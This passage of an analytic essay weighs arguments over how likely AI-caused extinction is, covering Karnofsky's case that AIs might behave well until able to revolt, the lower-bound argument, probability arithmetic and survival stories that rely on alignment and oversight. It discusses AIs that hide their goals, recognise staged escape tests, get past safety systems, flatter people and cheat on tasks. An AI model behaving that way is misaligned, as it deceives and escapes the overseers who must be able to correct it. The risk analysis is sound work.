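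The 2023 letter is good evidence of how companies behave before a disaster, but weaker evidence of what they or governments would do after one. The reply about later checkpoints holds only if the AI almost never fails at hacking, trading or hiding, and Karnofsky's human-level AIs would sometimes fail, as human criminals do.

Scenarios that rely on existing means also include more steps that people could observe. In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story, the AI never has to automate the economy in public view or acquire anybody's weapons. An AI that relies on robots and pathogens may have to do both. But people may not recognise the significance of these steps at the time, particularly if they are profiting from the robots.

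### From quiet to open revolt

In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives a reply that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He expects some warning signs of an AI takeover but doubts that people could always respond in time. Rebels mostly avoid small, doomed attacks and wait until enough others will join them, so a country can go from quiet to fighting very quickly. AIs might likewise behave well, apart from scattered incidents, until they had a real chance of winning.

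History supports Karnofsky's point about speed. Tunisia's president fled the country in January 2011, four weeks after the protests against him began. Quick revolts often fail, though, as most of the European revolutions of 1848 did. Karnofsky's point is therefore a good reason not to count on a long warning, but it doesn't give us reason to think that the AIs would win.

The comparison also makes AIs look harder to test than they are. Researchers can repeatedly stage an apparent chance to escape and see when an AI takes it, whereas a government can't put the same rebel through many fake uprisings. A clever enough AI might still recognise that the chance was staged.

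### The lower-bound argument

Proponents' main defence of near-certainty accepts that known means have weaknesses and appeals to what a superintelligence would do about them. In full, the lower-bound argument is:

1. A sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone by some known means.
2. A superintelligence would be at least that capable.
3. It would use the known means unless it found something better.
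4. So a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would be at least as likely to succeed as an AI limited to the known means.

The argument is valid, and it rebuts the objection that a superintelligence would never bother with a particular plan. But it only sets a minimum probability. If the best known means has a 0.3 chance of killing everyone, a superintelligence has at least a 0.3 chance of doing so. The true figure could be 0.3 or 0.9, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

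Yudkowsky's original version set a much higher minimum for the harm an AI could do. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that the known physical limits on nanotechnology are "sufficient to carry the point", which is true if self-copying machines work as he describes. Replacing those machines with a pandemic makes the minimum easier to believe but also lower, because pandemics leave survivors. Powerful greenhouse gases might leave none, but people could well stop the AI before it had made enough gas.

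To get from 0.3 to 0.9, proponents have to rely on what a superintelligence would invent. Yudkowsky and Soares support this partly with another lower bound, on speed. In their online supplement *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Suppose it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing:

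1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

An AI could then think 10,000 times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a bound on what is physically possible, not a prediction of how anyone will build an AI.

The bound also applies only to thinking. At that speed, waiting a month for an experiment would be like waiting more than 800 years. To show that fast thinking could lead to a new weapon, someone has to estimate how many experiments the AI would need, how long they would take and what equipment they would require. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody is trying to estimate how long a superintelligence would take to develop particular technologies, or what resources it would need.

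Proponents add that a superintelligence could prepare several attacks at once and that only one would have to work. If seven attacks were independent and each had a 0.3 chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7^7, or about 0.92. But the attacks would hardly be independent, because isolated communities would hinder every contagious disease and the first failed attack would put people on guard against the others.

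The lower-bound argument therefore supports near-certainty only if we also assume that a superintelligence would find something far better than any means we know. The appeal to existing means was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. It may be true, but nobody has tested it.

### One cause for every ability

Sceptics can also make extinction look too unlikely by multiplying probabilities. The RAND team listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction. If, for illustration, each has a 0.575 chance of being in place and they are independent, the chance of having all four is 0.575^4, or about 0.11.

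An AI's skills in biology, persuasion and running factories may not be independent. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* points out that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), although evolution never selected for either. One general ability produced both skills. If AI acquires such an ability, it might become good at all three at about the same time.

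Suppose superintelligence has a 0.5 chance of arriving. With it, each of the four requirements has a 0.95 chance of being in place, and without it, a 0.2 chance. Each still has an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575, but the chance of all four is very different:

- with superintelligence: 0.95^4 ≈ 0.81
- without it: 0.2^4 = 0.0016
- overall: 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.41

The shared cause raises the total from 0.11 to 0.41. Forecasters have overlooked shared causes in ordinary events too. In August 2015 Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. But a candidate popular enough to survive the first few stages was likely to survive the others.

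Even so, 0.41 is well below 0.9. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody has built a superintelligence, so the relevant figure for them is 0.81, and the shared cause can't raise it further. To reach 0.9, they would need each requirement to have a chance of about 0.974, given that the earlier ones were in place, where the example has 0.95. No evidence is precise enough to distinguish the two.

One of RAND's four requirements is that the AI has the objective of causing human extinction, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously supply that objective. If a superintelligence were certain to meet the other three requirements, the probability of extinction would equal the probability that it had this objective.

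It is also unclear whether the abilities would arrive together. MIRI expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong ones to fall well outside the human range. Its best example of a rapid change is the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. Chess took much longer. A program first beat a human in a tournament game in 1967, but none won a match against the world champion until 1997. Recent progress in software looks more like Go, but AI is still much better at persuading people than it has been shown to be at helping a novice in a laboratory. An AI with two or three of the four requirements would be dangerous, but it would also give people a chance to learn what the next one might do.

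### Counting the ways to survive

Several people have estimated the risk by asking what would have to go wrong. One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book divides the argument into five stages, and estimates each on the assumption that the earlier ones have gone badly:

| Stage | Reviewer's chance that it goes badly |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence that acts on goals | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training leaves it with dangerous goals | 0.3 |
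| Better alignment methods also fail | 0.3 |
| No near-disaster makes people shut AI down first | 0.4 |
| It is able to kill or disempower everyone | 0.8 |

The product is about 2.6%. The reviewer calls this estimate rosy but still finds it appalling. Even with a 90% chance of failure at each stage, the total would be only 59%.

The means of catastrophe affect only the last stage. If the reviewer became certain that an AI could cause the catastrophe, the total would rise from 2.6% to 3.2%. For a sceptic of this kind, the existing-means reply addresses the wrong stage, since the real disagreement is over whether training will produce dangerous goals. But the reviewer's 0.8 for the last stage would be enough to refute a 90% claim, because the total couldn't exceed 80% however sure Yudkowsky and Soares were of everything else.

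The reviewer may have made Silver's mistake. If both ordinary training and better methods had failed, the problem would probably be harder than we thought and the AI better at hiding, so a useful near-disaster would be less likely. Raising the probability of the third stage to 0.6 and the fourth to 0.7 would bring the total to about 9%.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, published in the journal Philosophy of AI, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways:

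- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment:* powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- *Oversight:* people reliably detect and disable the AIs that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ways have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this for several imaginary people. Someone who gives each way of surviving a 50% chance gets a 6.25% chance of destruction, and a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%.

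To compare these numbers with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, we have to leave out the two plateaus, because the book assumes that somebody has built the AI. The first column below comes from Cappelen and colleagues, and the second is the product of only their chances that alignment and oversight fail.

| Imaginary forecaster | Chance of destruction | Chance once extremely powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|
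| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 65.6% | 81% |

None of the estimates reaches 90%, even though Cappelen and colleagues use a much broader outcome than extinction. They also count a drastic, lasting fall in population and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and they allow a few thousand years for any of these to happen. A total of 90% would require giving each of the four ways of surviving only about a 2.6% chance.

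The numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on small choices. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four ways of surviving a 5% to 25% chance, and they report a roughly 24% to 81% chance of destruction. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75^4). They conclude that the risk is at least 5%, which is easier to defend than any exact number. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving us must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%.

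They also have an argument for pessimism that doesn't depend on the first superintelligence winning at once, which is that oversight has to keep working for thousands of years and small risks accumulate. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would produce about a 95% chance of catastrophe over 3,000 years. That is close to certainty, but it assumes that people never get better at preventing the danger. It also has little to do with MIRI's fear that disaster would follow soon after somebody built a superintelligence.

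A technical plateau is less comforting if AI could cause a catastrophe with existing means, because it could then be dangerous before it was superhuman. Cappelen and colleagues mention millions of human-level AIs running much of the economy and many weapons. But if such AIs had to spend years building robots first, people would have longer to ban or catch them.

### Power, whoever holds it

Nielsen thinks arguing over whether AI will go rogue misses the main danger, which is the power superintelligence would give to whoever used it. An AI that obeyed the wrong person could be as deadly as one that went rogue. People who find a rogue AI implausible may therefore dismiss the whole risk too quickly.

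If Nielsen is right, alignment protects us less completely than it appears to. Companies might build AIs that do exactly what their owners want, and a cultist or an army might own one. The existing-means reply fits this view well because it shows what a malicious owner could do. It doesn't show that extinction is nearly certain, and Nielsen doesn't claim that it does. He admits that the scenarios are uncertain but thinks they still justify deep concern.

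*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover, human takeover and new destructive technologies as separate challenges. Separating them is better for estimating the risks, because judging an AI's goals requires different evidence from judging a dictator's intentions. Nielsen's approach is more useful for choosing defences, because a system that detects new diseases works regardless of who released them.

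His advice is more controversial. In a postscript from June 2025 he argues that much work on alignment speeds up the development of dangerous AI by making AI easier to sell. His example is training models on human ratings, which made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market and helped start a race between companies. He would rather people strengthened governance and defences outside those companies, but when he asks himself exactly what to do instead, he answers "I wish I knew". He may be right that alignment has helped companies sell AI, but he also accepts that controlling AI might be necessary. Less work on alignment would leave the danger of rogue AI unchanged unless it also slowed the companies down.

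### What to do at 5% and at 90%

Even a 5% chance of extinction would be an extraordinary risk to accept, so people who disagree about the number can agree that governments should act, though they disagree about how. MIRI wants governments to halt development, and considers the odds of aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade extraordinarily low. Barnett and colleagues would keep releasing AI and correcting it, because they think the most plausible risks are those with precedents, such as flattery and cheating on tasks.

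By the arithmetic of survival stories, progress in alignment research matters more if extinction is nearly certain. If research raises the chance of alignment by ten percentage points, the risk falls from 6.25% to 5% for the moderate optimist and from about 66% to 58% for the pessimist, a reduction nearly six times as large. MIRI's case for a halt therefore depends on its belief that research can't make that much progress in time, as well as on its high estimate of the risk.

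Cappelen and colleagues show that different ways of surviving can also require conflicting policies. People counting on oversight should prevent every accident they can, but a frightening accident may be what persuades governments to agree to a ban. They imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt the research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't suggest letting the city be destroyed, but they want campaigners to be ready to use accidents and near-accidents to argue for a ban. Peaceful coexistence with AIs might require a different policy, such as giving them rights so that they have less reason to fight us.

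Michael Vermeer of RAND recommends precautions, such as better pandemic surveillance, that don't depend on anyone's estimate of how likely extinction is. These precautions would help least against whatever a superintelligence might invent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to come from such inventions, so they would have little reason to accept the precautions in place of a halt.
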